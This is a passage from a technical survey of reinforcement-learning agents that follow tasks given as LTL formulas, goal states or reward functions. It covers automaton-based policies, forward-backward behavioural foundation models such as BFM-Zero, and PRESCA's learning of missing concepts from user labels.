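For $\neg s\ \mathsf{U}\ l$, if the agent is outside storage and the ladder isn't at the docker yet, the last rule gives "false, or (true and $\neg s\ \mathsf{U}\ l$)", which simplifies to the original formula. If the agent enters storage before the delivery, the formula becomes false and the task has failed. If the ladder is at the docker, the formula becomes true and the task has succeeded. Only these three formulas can arise, and they are the memory states of an automaton.

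Applying the same procedure to $\mathsf{F}\,l \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg s$ leaves $\mathsf{G}\,\neg s$ after the delivery. That formula never progresses to true, so a training scheme that gives reward only when the formula becomes true would never reward the delivery.

Formulas of this kind need a different criterion for success. A Büchi automaton has some memory states marked as accepting, and it accepts an endless run if the run visits accepting states infinitely often. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{red} \wedge \mathsf{FG}\,\textit{yellow}$, which requires a robot to visit a red zone once and eventually to stay in a yellow zone forever. After the robot has visited red, $\mathsf{FG}\,\textit{yellow}$ remains. No single step shows whether the permanent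 stay has begun, so the automaton has an optional jump to another state, labelled $\mathsf{G}\,\textit{yellow}$. Taking the jump commits the robot to staying in yellow. Every further step there counts as a visit to an accepting state, and a single step outside yellow means failure.

A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton is one in which all the guessing happens in such jumps. Standard programs can construct one for any LTL formula, and the policy treats the jump as an extra action that changes the memory without moving the robot. Jackermeier and colleagues note that the computation needed to construct the automaton grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula in the worst case.

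### Policies that take a formula as input

An engineer who knows the formula in advance can train a separate policy for each state of its automaton. This doesn't work for formulas that users write after training, because the agent has never encountered their automata. Four systems instead use a single policy that receives a description of the current task along with the state of the environment, and the form of the description differs between systems.

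| System | What the network receives about the task | What training samples | What happens with a new formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | The remaining formula, as a graph | Formulas | A program rewrites the formula after each step |
| DeepLTL | A sequence of combinations of concepts to reach and to avoid | Such sequences | A program builds the whole automaton and lists the paths to success, and a learned estimate selects one |
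| StructLTL | A sequence of short Boolean formulas to make true and to keep false | Such sequences | The same search as in DeepLTL |
| SemLTL | A list of numbers computed from the formulas that label the current automaton state | Formulas | A program builds each automaton state when the agent reaches it |

Vaezipoor and colleagues train LTL2Action by drawing a new formula at the start of each episode (one run in the environment). The agent receives 1 if the formula progresses to true and −1 if it progresses to false, either of which ends the episode. The reward is 0 at every other step. The policy's input includes the remaining formula, so the reward depends only on the current step. The same remedy worked for the courier. Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that an optimal policy with this input gets as much reward as an optimal policy whose input is the entire history.

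LTL2Action represents each formula as a tree, with operators at the branching points and concepts at the leaves, and uses a neural network to process it. In its experiments, a network designed for graphs generalised better to new formulas than two designed for sequences. To save training time, LTL2Action also pretrains the network on LTL formulas before training it in the target environment. One of its task sets contains about $10^{39}$ possible tasks, so the agent can train on only a tiny fraction of them.

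The network still has to learn from rewards what "until" and "eventually" mean, which is hard. The scheme also works only for formulas that a finite run can show to be true or false. A patrol formula such as $\mathsf{GF}\,\textit{gate}$ never progresses to true or false, so it gives the agent no signal.

*DeepLTL* (2024), by Jackermeier and Abate, takes the temporal operators out of the network's input. A program builds the automaton for the user's formula and searches it for paths that lead to a cycle containing an accepting state. It turns each path into a sequence of steps that list which combinations of concepts to reach and which to avoid. The policy takes a sequence of this kind as input and trains on random ones. Because the search looks for cycles, DeepLTL can also handle tasks that never end.

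Lists of combinations become long when many concepts can be true together. Jackermeier and colleagues give an example with four concepts, where the automaton moves on if the true concepts are exactly $\{a\}$, $\{a,b\}$, $\{a,d\}$ or $\{a,b,d\}$. The formula $a \wedge \neg c$ covers all four cases. Their system, StructLTL, computes the shortest such formula for every step with an algorithm also used to simplify digital circuits. The network learns one representation per concept, combines these into representations of "and" clauses, and combines the clauses into a representation of the step. It then adjusts the current step's representation to account for later steps, giving nearby ones more weight. An earlier workshop version from 2025 used a general graph network for the formulas. In the 2026 experiments, such a network learned fast at first but became unstable as the formulas grew more complex.

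SemLTL, from Abate and colleagues, goes back to using the formula itself, but a program processes it instead of the network. Each automaton state is labelled with one or two LTL formulas that describe what remains to be done, and the program computes a fixed list of numbers from this label. One kind of number measures how much a concept would help right now. To compute it, the program replaces each temporal part of the formula with a true-or-false variable and finds the share of assignments that make the whole formula true. Visiting red changes the formula from $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{red} \wedge \mathsf{FG}\,\textit{yellow}$ to $\mathsf{FG}\,\textit{yellow}$, which raises the share from one in four to one in two, so red scores +0.25. Visiting yellow first leaves the formula unchanged, so it scores 0.

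This measure is crude, since it also gives one in four to $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{red} \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{red}$, which no run can satisfy. Abate and colleagues accept this because the measure works well for the formulas people tend to write.

All of these systems perform better, or need less training, when they start with easy tasks. In a grid of letters, SemLTL starts training with single goals such as "reach $a$" and "avoid $a$ until you reach $b$". Once the agent succeeds in 90% of recent episodes, the tasks start to include alternatives. The final stage has up to three goals in a row, as well as goals that the agent must keep revisiting. This training happens before the user makes a request. StructLTL trains for 20 million steps in one environment and 200 million in another, far more than the controllers of Illanes and colleagues need for a single goal, but it needs no more training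 for a new formula. On the warehouse tasks, building the automaton takes about 0.4 seconds, and the network takes 0.2 milliseconds to make each decision.

### The parcel example

Many systems simplify the problem further by giving the policy only the next subgoal. This makes training easier but can lead the agent into a dead end. Abate and colleagues demonstrate this in a small grid world adapted from Vaezipoor and colleagues' example with self-locking doors.

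The agent stands in front of two rooms. Each room contains a parcel, but one also contains a hammer and the other a wrench. A one-way conveyor belt leads into each room, so the agent can't switch rooms after entering one. The task is either "get a parcel, then the hammer", $\mathsf{F}(\textit{parcel} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\textit{hammer})$, or the same with the wrench, and both are equally likely.

A policy that receives only the next subgoal gets the input "reach a parcel" in both cases. Let $x$ be the probability that it enters the hammer room. Since the input is the same, $x$ is the same for both tasks. Even if the agent never makes another mistake, its chance of success is

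$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,x + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-x) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

No amount of training changes this, because $x$ cancels out.

SemLTL's measure of immediate help doesn't solve the problem either, because a parcel helps equally in both tasks and neither tool helps before the agent has a parcel. SemLTL therefore also computes a value for each pair of concepts. It progresses the formula as if the first concept had just become true, then checks how often the second concept appears among simple ways of satisfying what is left. In the hammer task, $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{hammer}$ is left after the parcel, and every simple way of satisfying it includes the hammer, so the pair (parcel, hammer) gets the maximum value of 1. In the wrench task, (parcel, wrench) gets 1 instead. The policy thus has different inputs for the two tasks before it chooses a conveyor belt. In the experiment, SemLTL quickly learned the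 optimal policy, while a version without the pair values stayed at 50%.

Jackermeier and colleagues found the same weakness in a larger environment. A robot moves among coloured zones, and when it first enters a purple zone, all green zones disappear. The formula $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{purple} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\textit{green}$ allows either order, but the robot can succeed only if it visits green first. GenZ-LTL, a recent system by Guo and colleagues that pursues one subgoal at a time, succeeded in 51% of runs, DeepLTL in 90% and StructLTL in 95%. On a longer formula with four colours and an extra condition, the success rates were 13%, 47% and 81%. Looking ahead helps, but a policy that receives the whole sequence can still fail to make full use of it.

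### Success on unseen formulas

Abate and colleagues tested SemLTL on a seven-by-seven grid where twelve letters each appear twice, and on a robot moving among zones of eight colours. They took some formulas from earlier papers and generated larger ones from patterns. In "Changing bans", the agent must reach three goals in a row, avoiding a different thing before each, and can choose from three such sequences. In "One ban", it must reach four goals in a row while avoiding the same thing throughout, and can choose from six or eight such sequences. In "Reaction rules", it must reach a goal while following eight rules of the form "if you come across this, you must afterwards visit one of those two".

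| Environment and formulas | Automaton states | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL | States SemLTL built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, earlier papers | 9 | 67% | 98% | 98% | 4.1 |
| Letters, changing bans | 233 | 57% | No action | 99% | 5.4 |
| Letters, one ban | 1,072 | 12% | No action | 91% | 6.8 |
| Letters, reaction rules | 300 | 74% | No action | 100% | 2.8 |
| Zones, earlier papers | 9 | 52% | 93% | 92% | 3.4 |
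| Zones, changing bans | 83 | 66% | 98% | 93% | 5.1 |
| Zones, one ban | 1,162 | 39% | No action | 79% | 6.7 |
| Zones, reaction rules | 107 | 74% | No action | 98% | 3.0 |

"No action" means that DeepLTL didn't produce an action within ten minutes. It was still listing the paths through the automaton, which it has to do before its policy gets any input. A fully connected automaton with only nine states has 986,409 paths that never repeat a state. When this search did finish, DeepLTL matched SemLTL or did slightly better. SemLTL avoids the search by building only the states that the agent reaches, typically three to seven, even when the full automaton has over a thousand.

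Some of these formulas differ more from the training formulas than others. The final training stage in the letter grid already includes three goals in a row with things to avoid, so some of the test formulas from earlier papers differ from the training formulas only in their letters. Training never samples formulas with the form of the reaction rules, which makes the 98% and 100% results on those rules more impressive.

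Jackermeier and colleagues tested StructLTL in the coloured zones with the vanishing green and in a warehouse, where the agent carries crates and vases between regions. They trained ten policies for each method and ran every policy 512 times on each formula. Across eight formulas in the zones, StructLTL succeeded in 92% to 99% of runs, DeepLTL in 78% to 96% and LTL2Action in 18% to 91%. Across ten formulas in the warehouse, StructLTL succeeded in 80% to 99%, DeepLTL in 52% to 99% and LTL2Action in 6% to 98%. On the earlier task of carrying a crate to a region without putting it down on the way, StructLTL reached 95%, DeepLTL 67% and LTL2Action 41%. DeepLTL did better than StructLTL (88% against 80%) on one warehouse formula, which requires the agent to visit the first of three places empty-handed.

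Success rate can't be measured on tasks that never end, because no finite test can show that an agent would keep going forever. Both 2026 papers instead count how often the agent reaches an accepting state or completes an accepting cycle within a fixed number of steps. StructLTL completed more cycles than DeepLTL on 17 of the 18 formulas for such tasks.

Neither paper compares StructLTL with SemLTL. StructLTL uses the same path search as DeepLTL, so it would probably also stall on automata with hundreds of states. SemLTL has no published results in the warehouse, where several concepts are often true at the same time.

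### What a formula cannot ask for

A user can build formulas only from concepts that already have a grounding, a limitation that Jackermeier and colleagues acknowledge in their own method and its predecessors. Learning a missing concept, as PRESCA does, would supply the grounding but would not teach the policy how to act on the concept. StructLTL has trained representations only for known concepts, and the length of SemLTL's list of numbers depends on the vocabulary, so either policy would need more training to use a new concept.

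Agents can also fail on unfamiliar combinations of known concepts. In one warehouse experiment, Jackermeier and colleagues limited training to combinations of two concepts and then tested combinations of three. When the agent had to carry a crate and a vase into a given region together, DeepLTL succeeded in 70% to 78% of runs. When it also had to put both down there, success fell to between 4% and 12%. StructLTL succeeded in 95% to 97% of runs on the first task and 77% to 96% on the second. This is probably because DeepLTL learns a separate representation for each combination and was not trained on the new ones, while StructLTL builds their representations from familiar parts.

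A correct formula can also give the agent too little guidance to learn the task. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, 2026) describes formulas that leave out trap states in the environment or use concepts that don't quite fit it. Ambadkar's program AutoSpec examines the failed attempts, finds the subgoal where they go wrong and makes the formula more detailed. It can tighten a concept, add a waypoint, split the region where the agent starts, or add an alternative path. Any behaviour that satisfies the refined formula is meant to satisfy the user's original formula too. This only helps an agent whose policy can still be trained.

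Some limits would remain even with a better network. Suppose a user chooses a tolerated error and a tolerated risk, and wants a guarantee that the learned policy will be within that error of the best possible one, except with that risk. The algorithm must also be able to state in advance how many steps it will need for an environment of a given size. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that such a guarantee is possible if and only if a fixed number of steps always suffices to decide whether the formula is true.

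Very few useful formulas pass this test. "Red at the next step" does, but "eventually red" doesn't, because red might come at any later time.

A world with two buttons shows the problem. Each press of the good button leads to the goal with a tiny probability $p$, and each press of the bad button leads to a dead end with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. An agent that always presses the good button reaches the goal with probability 1, while one that always presses the bad button never does. But after $n$ presses, the probability that any press has had an effect is at most $np$. However many presses an algorithm's guarantee allows, $p$ can be so small that the agent will almost certainly have learned nothing about which button is which.

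The systems above avoid the problem by training on a discounted reward, which changes the objective. If $p$ is tiny, the goal is so far off that its discounted value is close to zero, and choosing the wrong button barely lowers the return. The policy with the highest discounted return may therefore not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Abate and colleagues know of discounting schemes that remove this discrepancy in theory, but they use ordinary discounting because it gives a better training signal in practice. Their success rates were measured in particular environments and are not guaranteed in others.

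*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) recovers a guarantee for all LTL formulas by letting the number of steps depend on one additional parameter. In the world with two buttons, a known lower limit on $p$ would be enough, because the agent could then work out how long to keep pressing for something to almost certainly happen.

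## Tasks given as goal states or reward functions

Every formula in the last section uses concepts that someone has grounded in advance. A user can also specify a task without formulas, by giving the agent a state to reach or a reward function that assigns a number to each state. Some agents accept such tasks after training and act on them zero-shot.

### Policies that take a goal state as input

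An ordinary value function estimates the return an agent can expect from a state in one fixed task. In 2015, Schaul and colleagues proposed universal value functions, which take a goal $g$ as a second input. A single network estimates $V(s, g)$ for every goal, and it can give reasonable estimates for new goals that resemble its training goals. A goal-conditioned policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ also takes the goal as an input. The reward is usually 1 when the agent reaches the goal and 0 at every other step.

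An untrained agent rarely reaches a goal by chance, so this reward gives it very little to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues addressed this in 2017 with hindsight relabelling. Suppose the agent's goal is the docker but it ends up at the crafting station. The training program stores the run as a failure, then stores a copy in which the goal is the crafting station and the last step earns a reward of 1. The copy is valid training data because the goal doesn't affect how the environment responds to the agent's actions.

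*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for goal-conditioned policies on OGBench, a benchmark of simulated robots that move through mazes or handle objects, where the agent learns from stored runs. Over nine tasks, a goal-conditioned policy succeeded 37.7% of the time. Agents that used the same learned representation of states but received a reward function succeeded 31.1% or 39.1% of the time, depending on how the system interpreted the reward. Goal-conditioned policies are therefore still far from reliable on this benchmark, even though it tests what they are trained to do.

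### What a goal state leaves out

*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf et al., 2026) describes goal-reaching as limited to indicator reward functions, which are 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Such a reward ignores how the agent gets there, apart from how long it takes, so the user can't use it to keep the agent out of storage or make it walk softly.

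A goal state can also specify too much, because a complete state records where every object is, including those the user doesn't care about. If the user's example shows the ladder at the docker and the broken ladder still in storage, the agent has to craft its ladder from the plank. The agent may still walk through storage on its way to the plank, so this goal state doesn't capture a wish to stay out of storage.

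Order is easier to recover because a program can give the agent one goal state after another. But the policy then receives only the next subgoal, so it can reach the same dead end as the agent in the parcel example.

### Successor features

A reward function can assign a number to every state, so it can include penalties as well as a goal. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) defines zero-shot reinforcement learning as a problem in which the environment stays the same, the agent receives the reward function after training, and it must act well without further training, planning or substantial computation.

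Successor features, which Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, solve this for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. A feature is a number that the agent can compute at each step. With features $\phi_t$ at step $t$ and a list of weights $w$, the reward is $r_t = \phi_t^\top w$, where the notation means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The weights don't change over time, so they can move outside the sum that defines the value of a policy:

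$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_t^\top w\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_t\Big]^\top w = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. The successor features $\psi^\pi$ are the expected discounted total of each feature. They depend on the policy and the environment but not on the weights, so an agent can learn them before any user states a reward.

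As an example with invented numbers, suppose the first feature is 1 at the step when the agent delivers the ladder, and the second is 1 at every step the agent is in storage. The discount factor is 0.9, and step numbering starts at 0. Under one policy, the agent is in storage at steps 2 and 3 and delivers the ladder at step 6. Under the other, it fetches the plank and delivers the ladder at step 9.

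| Policy | Delivery total | Storage total | Value with weights (10, 0) | Value with weights (10, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through storage | $0.9^6 = 0.531$ | $0.9^2 + 0.9^3 = 1.539$ | 5.31 | 2.24 |
| Plank | $0.9^9 = 0.387$ | 0 | 3.87 | 3.87 |

When a user cares only about delivery, the agent takes the route through storage. If the user adds a penalty of 2 for every step in storage, the agent takes the plank route instead. The switch happens at a penalty of about 0.94 per step. The agent needs only a few multiplications to work out which route to take.

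Generalised policy improvement lets the agent do better than picking one stored policy for the whole run. In each state, the agent works out the value of taking each action and then following whichever stored policy would do best from there, and it takes the action with the highest value. Suppose a user gives weights (0, 1), which reward time in storage. When the agent enters storage, carrying on with the stored policy has a value of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, while waiting a step before carrying on has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, so the agent waits. The same is true at every later step, so it never leaves. Its return from the start is 8.1, compared with 1.539 and 0 for the stored policies.

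The result is never worse than the best stored policy, but it can be far from optimal if no stored policy suits the new weights. In 2019, Borsa and colleagues removed the need for stored policies by training one network that takes the weights as input and predicts the successor features of the best policy for them. Someone still has to choose the features. Di Ventura and colleagues point out that features learned by a separate procedure are not guaranteed to be suitable for predicting successor features.

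### Forward-backward representations

Forward-backward representations (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) learn the features and the predictions together. They are based on $m^\pi(s,a,s^+)$, the expected discounted number of visits to state $s^+$ after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$, divided by how common $s^+$ is in the training data. For any reward function $r$, the value of the action is the average of $m^\pi(s,a,s^+)\,r(s^+)$ over states $s^+$ in the data.

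A table of visits between all pairs of states would be far too large, so the method approximates it with two networks:

$$m^{\pi_z}(s,a,s^+) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s^+)$$

Both networks output a list of $d$ numbers. The forward network $F$ describes where the agent is heading if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi_z$. The backward network $B$ describes $s^+$ as a destination. The task vector $z$, also a list of $d$ numbers, selects one policy from a large family.

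Training uses no rewards from the user's task. The program draws a random $z$ and adjusts the networks until they satisfy the rule that expected future visits equal the next state plus $\gamma$ times the visits expected from that state. Recorded transitions are enough for this step. Meanwhile, the policy $\pi_z$ learns to choose the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$.

When a user supplies a reward function, the system computes it on $N$ stored states and averages the reward times the backward output:

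$$z_r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(s_i)\,B(s_i)$$

Substituting the approximation into the formula for value shows that $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$ is the value of policy $\pi_{z_r}$ under the user's reward. The policy has already learned to maximise this quantity for the task vector $z_r$, so the agent can start acting at once. Touati and Ollivier proved that this policy is optimal for any bounded reward if the two networks represent the visits exactly.

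A tiny example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the data contain four states and the lists have two entries. The docker state has $B = (2, 0)$ and a reward of 1, the storage state has $B = (0, 2)$ and a reward of −0.5, and the other two have a reward of 0. The average is $z_r = (0.5, -0.25)$. If the forward output for this $z_r$ is (1, 3) for turning left and (0.8, 0.2) for turning right, the values are

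$$0.5 \times 1 - 0.25 \times 3 = -0.25, \qquad 0.5 \times 0.8 - 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.35$$

The agent turns right. Each state makes up a quarter of the data, so the expected discounted visits to it are a quarter of $F^\top B$. Turning left would have led to more visits to the docker (0.5 versus 0.4), but also many more to storage (1.5 versus 0.1).

For a goal state $g$, the system can use $z = B(g)$ directly, without averaging. The same policy can therefore take both goals and rewards. Researchers call a model that accepts both a behavioural foundation model.

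### BFM-Zero on a humanoid robot

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained such a model for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The model was trained in simulation for about 192 million steps, using 40 recordings of human motion, each several minutes long. The task vector has 256 entries. Users can prompt the trained policy with a pose, a motion or a reward function. For a motion, the system computes a new task vector at each step from the motion's next few frames.

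The test in simulation used 24 reward functions. Some rewarded the robot for standing, walking in a given direction, turning or sitting on the ground, and others for holding its wrists at a certain height. Eight combined moving or turning with arm positions. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and a run has 500 steps, so the total reward for a run is at most 500. The average was 221.9. On some of the tasks the robot cannot reach 500 because it starts upright and needs time to get into position.

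Performance also varies a lot around the average, because the system computes $z_r$ from a random sample of stored states, and different samples can produce different policies. For the reward for standing still, a few samples led to very poor behaviour. An idealised version, which had access to the full simulator state and no random variation in masses, friction and other physical properties, averaged 299.3 but could not run on the real robot.

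Li and colleagues also deployed the model on the physical robot without retraining it. The robot followed dances and walking styles, moved between poses, and got up after someone dragged it to the ground. On six motions, its joint error was about 40% higher than in simulation with the same kind of random variation. For tasks given as rewards, they report only demonstrations on the physical robot, including walking, crouching and raising the arms, so its success rate on these tasks is unknown.

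When an agent performs a task poorly, an engineer can search for a better task vector without changing the networks. With a 4 kg weight attached to its torso, the robot tried to stand on one leg and hit something within five seconds. After a search using more simulator runs, it balanced for over 15 seconds. The search means the method is no longer zero-shot, but it takes much less work than training a new policy.

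### When the features cannot represent the reward

Touati and Ollivier's guarantee for any reward assumes that the networks represent the visits exactly, which they can't do in a large environment. Two reward functions that produce the same 256 numbers also produce the same behaviour. More generally, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, note that these models give near-optimal policies only for rewards in the span of their state features, meaning rewards that are weighted sums of those features. If none of the features depends on how hard the robot's feet hit the floor, no choice of weights can reward soft steps.

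The usual response is to use least squares to find the weighted sum with the smallest average squared difference from the user's reward over the stored states. Forward-backward models do this implicitly when they compute the average described above. Tu and colleagues show that the closest reward can still be the wrong one, because when most states in the data have low rewards, the fit can get those roughly right while misrepresenting the rewards of the few states that matter.

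The fit can even reverse the user's wish. Suppose there is only one feature and ten stored states. The goal state has feature value 1 and reward 1, and the nine ordinary states have feature value −1 and reward 0.2. The least-squares weight is

$$z = \frac{1 \times 1 + 9 \times (-1 \times 0.2)}{10} = -0.08$$

The reconstructed reward is −0.08 at the goal and +0.08 everywhere else, so the agent avoids the goal. Any positive weight would have led the agent to the goal, but the squared error would have been larger.

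Tu and colleagues' method, BLS, starts from the least-squares answer and improves it. It divides the stored states into a high-reward set $G$ and a low-reward set $N$, and then adjusts $z$ to reduce

$$\log\sum_{s\in G} e^{-\phi(s)^\top z} + \log\sum_{s\in N} e^{\phi(s)^\top z} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\big(\phi(s)^\top z - \phi(s)^\top \hat z\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\hat z$ is the least-squares answer. The first two terms push the reconstructed rewards of the two sets apart, and the last keeps them close to the least-squares fit. In the example with one feature, the minimum is at $z = 1/\lambda - 0.08$, so with $\lambda = 5$ the weight becomes 0.12 and the agent heads for the goal. With $\lambda$ above 12.5, it would still avoid it.

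On OGBench, BLS raised the average success rate from 40.8% to 44.8% with forward-backward features and from 32.6% to 45.3% with TD-JEPA features. The adjustment took less than a second. Two earlier methods that adapt the task vector over 20 practice episodes did worse on average than plain least squares. But in one large maze, BLS lowered the success rate with forward-backward features from 51.5% to 45.7%, and the success rate for stacking or otherwise arranging two cubes remained very low, at 3.1%.

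BLS also can't enlarge the span, because it leaves the features unchanged. Jajoo and colleagues address that problem when training the features, before any user arrives. They have a network predict its own description of the next state, and find that the descriptions of different states become more alike during training, which shrinks the span. To counter this, they add a penalty that discourages correlated features. Adding more features doesn't reliably solve the problem on its own. In one of Tu and colleagues' mazes, least squares succeeded in 74.3% of runs with 50 features and 9.2% with 500, while BLS stayed at about 80% or higher throughout.

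The forward network predicts visits under particular physical conditions, so a change in the environment causes a different kind of failure. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that standard models collapse when they train on several versions of a coloured grid whose cells are in different places. They added a network that estimates from recent experience which environment the agent is in. On the G1 in simulation, with varying wind and gravity, this recovered much of the accuracy that a standard model lost.

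### Objectives that are not sums of rewards

This framework can't express some requests, even with perfect features. For example, an engineer can't specify that a robot should explore evenly by giving each state a fixed reward, because the value of visiting a place depends on how often the robot goes elsewhere. Bagatella and colleagues address such objectives, called general utilities, which can be any smooth function of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there.

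The courier from the earlier section has a task of this kind. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the courier takes the road on the first and second legs. The utility $p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2$ is 1 for each acceptable policy and 0 for the two unacceptable ones. No Markov reward function can make this distinction, but the utility does so without adding memory to the state.

Standard forward-backward policies are poorly suited to general utilities because they usually choose one action in each state with certainty, while some objectives require random choices, such as trying two actions equally often. Bagatella and colleagues' Soft FB therefore adds a bonus for randomness during training, and the length of the task vector determines how random a policy is. Once the user states the objective, the system draws 1,024 task vectors, estimates each policy's visits and keeps the policy with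 the best score. This search doesn't change the networks, but Di Ventura and colleagues would not count it as zero-shot under the strictest definition.

In a toy environment where the agent makes a single move and stays where it lands, Soft FB scored 0.90 on exploration, against 0.37 for the standard method. On a task with a constraint, Soft FB scored 0.65 and the standard method scored 0, but the 0.65 comes from three training runs and has a very wide margin of error. Both methods scored 0.99 on ordinary rewards. These figures are for versions with an additional network that models future visits, which makes training take more computation.

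As with the coffee routes, such a constraint applies to the average over runs, not to each run. But a limit of zero rules out storage completely if the system's estimates are correct.

### Adding a wish about manner

A user who can write a reward function can include a wish about manner as one more term, as in the weighted sums described earlier. Let $r_1$ be the reward for the delivery, $r_2$ the penalty for storage and $c$ its weight. Forward-backward models make the addition especially easy, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

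$$z_{r_1 + c\,r_2} = z_{r_1} + c\,z_{r_2}$$

The system can compute a task vector for each reward term once, then combine the vectors in different proportions. Li and colleagues made the robot walk backwards with its arms raised by adding together a reward for moving backwards and a reward for raising the arms.

Some preferences about how the robot moves are built into the policy during training. Li and colleagues gave their policy an additional reward for moving like the people in the recordings and penalized it for slipping feet, joints near their limits and similar faults. Leaving out the penalties hardly affected the results in simulation but made the real robot highly unstable. These rewards and penalties shape the response to every prompt, and a user can't switch them off at run time.

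The user's own reward term must be something a program can calculate from the stored states. BFM-Zero computes each reward on 400,000 of these states, too many for a person to judge one at a time. Grigsby and colleagues describe a recent alternative that updates the task vector while the agent acts and collects rewards, but something still has to supply those rewards.

In the ladder world, an engineer with the map coordinates can write the storage penalty in one line. A user who has only the agent's encoded images would first need a grounding for *in_storage_area*, such as a classifier like PRESCA's. Even then, if the model's features don't distinguish the storage area from the cells around it, the agent will treat those cells as storage too or ignore the penalty.

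## Preferences stated in concepts the agent has to learn

An agent that receives only images can't follow a user's preference that it stay out of storage unless it can recognize the concept *in_storage_area* in those images. PRESCA, the system of Soni and colleagues, learns to recognize the missing concept from the user's answers to yes-or-no questions about single images. Most of the method deals with choosing which images to show, because users have limited patience for labelling.

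### Symbols as a shared language

*Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021), an earlier position paper by some of the same researchers, argues that people and AI systems need a shared vocabulary of named concepts, whether or not the system uses such concepts in its own reasoning. Without one, people must either learn to read the system's internal representations or exchange raw data with it, such as images and clips of behaviour. Comparing clips makes sense mainly for tacit tasks, which people can do but can't easily describe.

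The concepts also have to be the user's own. A learning system may form its own abstractions, but Kambhampati and colleagues see little reason to expect these to match human ones. They want groundings that approximate how the user would apply each word, and they expect every learned grounding to contain errors and most starting vocabularies to have gaps. They support the argument with examples from their own research rather than a test of whether users find symbols easier. PRESCA is their group's attempt to fill these gaps in vocabulary.

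### From a known concept to likely examples

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent is in storage in 5% of all states. A user would have to label about 2,000 randomly chosen states to provide 100 positive examples. PRESCA looks for states that are more likely to be positive examples by linking the new concept to one that is already grounded.

In the ladder world, the known concept could be *has_broken_ladder*. The agent can pick up the broken ladder only inside the storage area, so it must have been there just before it got the ladder. More generally, if the unknown concept $T$ is the only cause of the known concept $K$, then for any step from state $s$ to state $s'$

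$$K(s) = \text{false} \ \text{ and } \ K(s') = \text{true} \quad \Rightarrow \quad T(s) = \text{true}.$$

The user can state this link, or a program can derive it from a planning model like the one Illanes and colleagues wrote for their office.

The agent then explores by choosing actions at random. Each time it picks up the broken ladder, the system saves the preceding state as a "seed", a likely example of being in storage. In the experiments, the system collects 40 seeds. If the known concept has an accurate grounding and only one cause, the system accepts the seeds without asking the user.

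In every seed, the agent is about to pick up the broken ladder, so a classifier trained only on the seeds might learn to recognise that moment instead of the storage area. The system therefore starts short random walks from the seeds and asks the user about the states along the way. This relies on what Soni and colleagues call locality, the assumption that a concept true in one state usually stays true for a few steps. For negative examples, the system asks about randomly chosen states, assuming that any given concept is rarely true. Once it has 100 positive and 200 negative examples, it trains an image classifier on them.

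Both assumptions suit the storage area better than they suit some other concepts. "Crossing the threshold" is true only for a moment, and "indoors" may be true almost everywhere. The user's answers still keep the labels correct in these cases, but the system has to ask more questions.

The finished classifier becomes part of the vocabulary, and the agent trains again with a penalty in every state that the classifier marks as storage. The penalty must outweigh what the agent gains from the shortcut.

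### Chains of unknown concepts

The system may not know *has_broken_ladder* either. If the nearest known concept is *ladder_at_docker*, the user has to supply a chain of causes in which being in storage leads to having the broken ladder, which leads to having a ladder, which leads to a ladder at the docker. PRESCA works backwards along this chain. The states just before a ladder is delivered to the docker are examples of *has_ladder*. A classifier trained on those can detect when the agent obtains a ladder, and the states just before that are candidates for *has_broken_ladder*. Repeating the process once more gives candidates for being in the storage area.

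The agent can also make a ladder from a plank, so some of the candidates for *has_broken_ladder* will show an agent carrying a plank. The system asks the user to confirm each candidate when a concept has more than one cause, or when it found the candidate with a learned classifier, which could be wrong.

The classifiers for the intermediate concepts only have to be good enough to find seeds, so PRESCA trains them with far fewer labels than accurate classifiers would need. The user draws a box around the part that shows the concept in each of 15 seed images. The system then searches a large set of unlabelled images for similar patches. It measures similarity with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each patch into a short list of numbers. For each box, the system labels the 5% of images with the closest match as positive examples. It labels the 75% of images that match the boxes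 least well on average as negative examples. Some of these automatic labels will be wrong.

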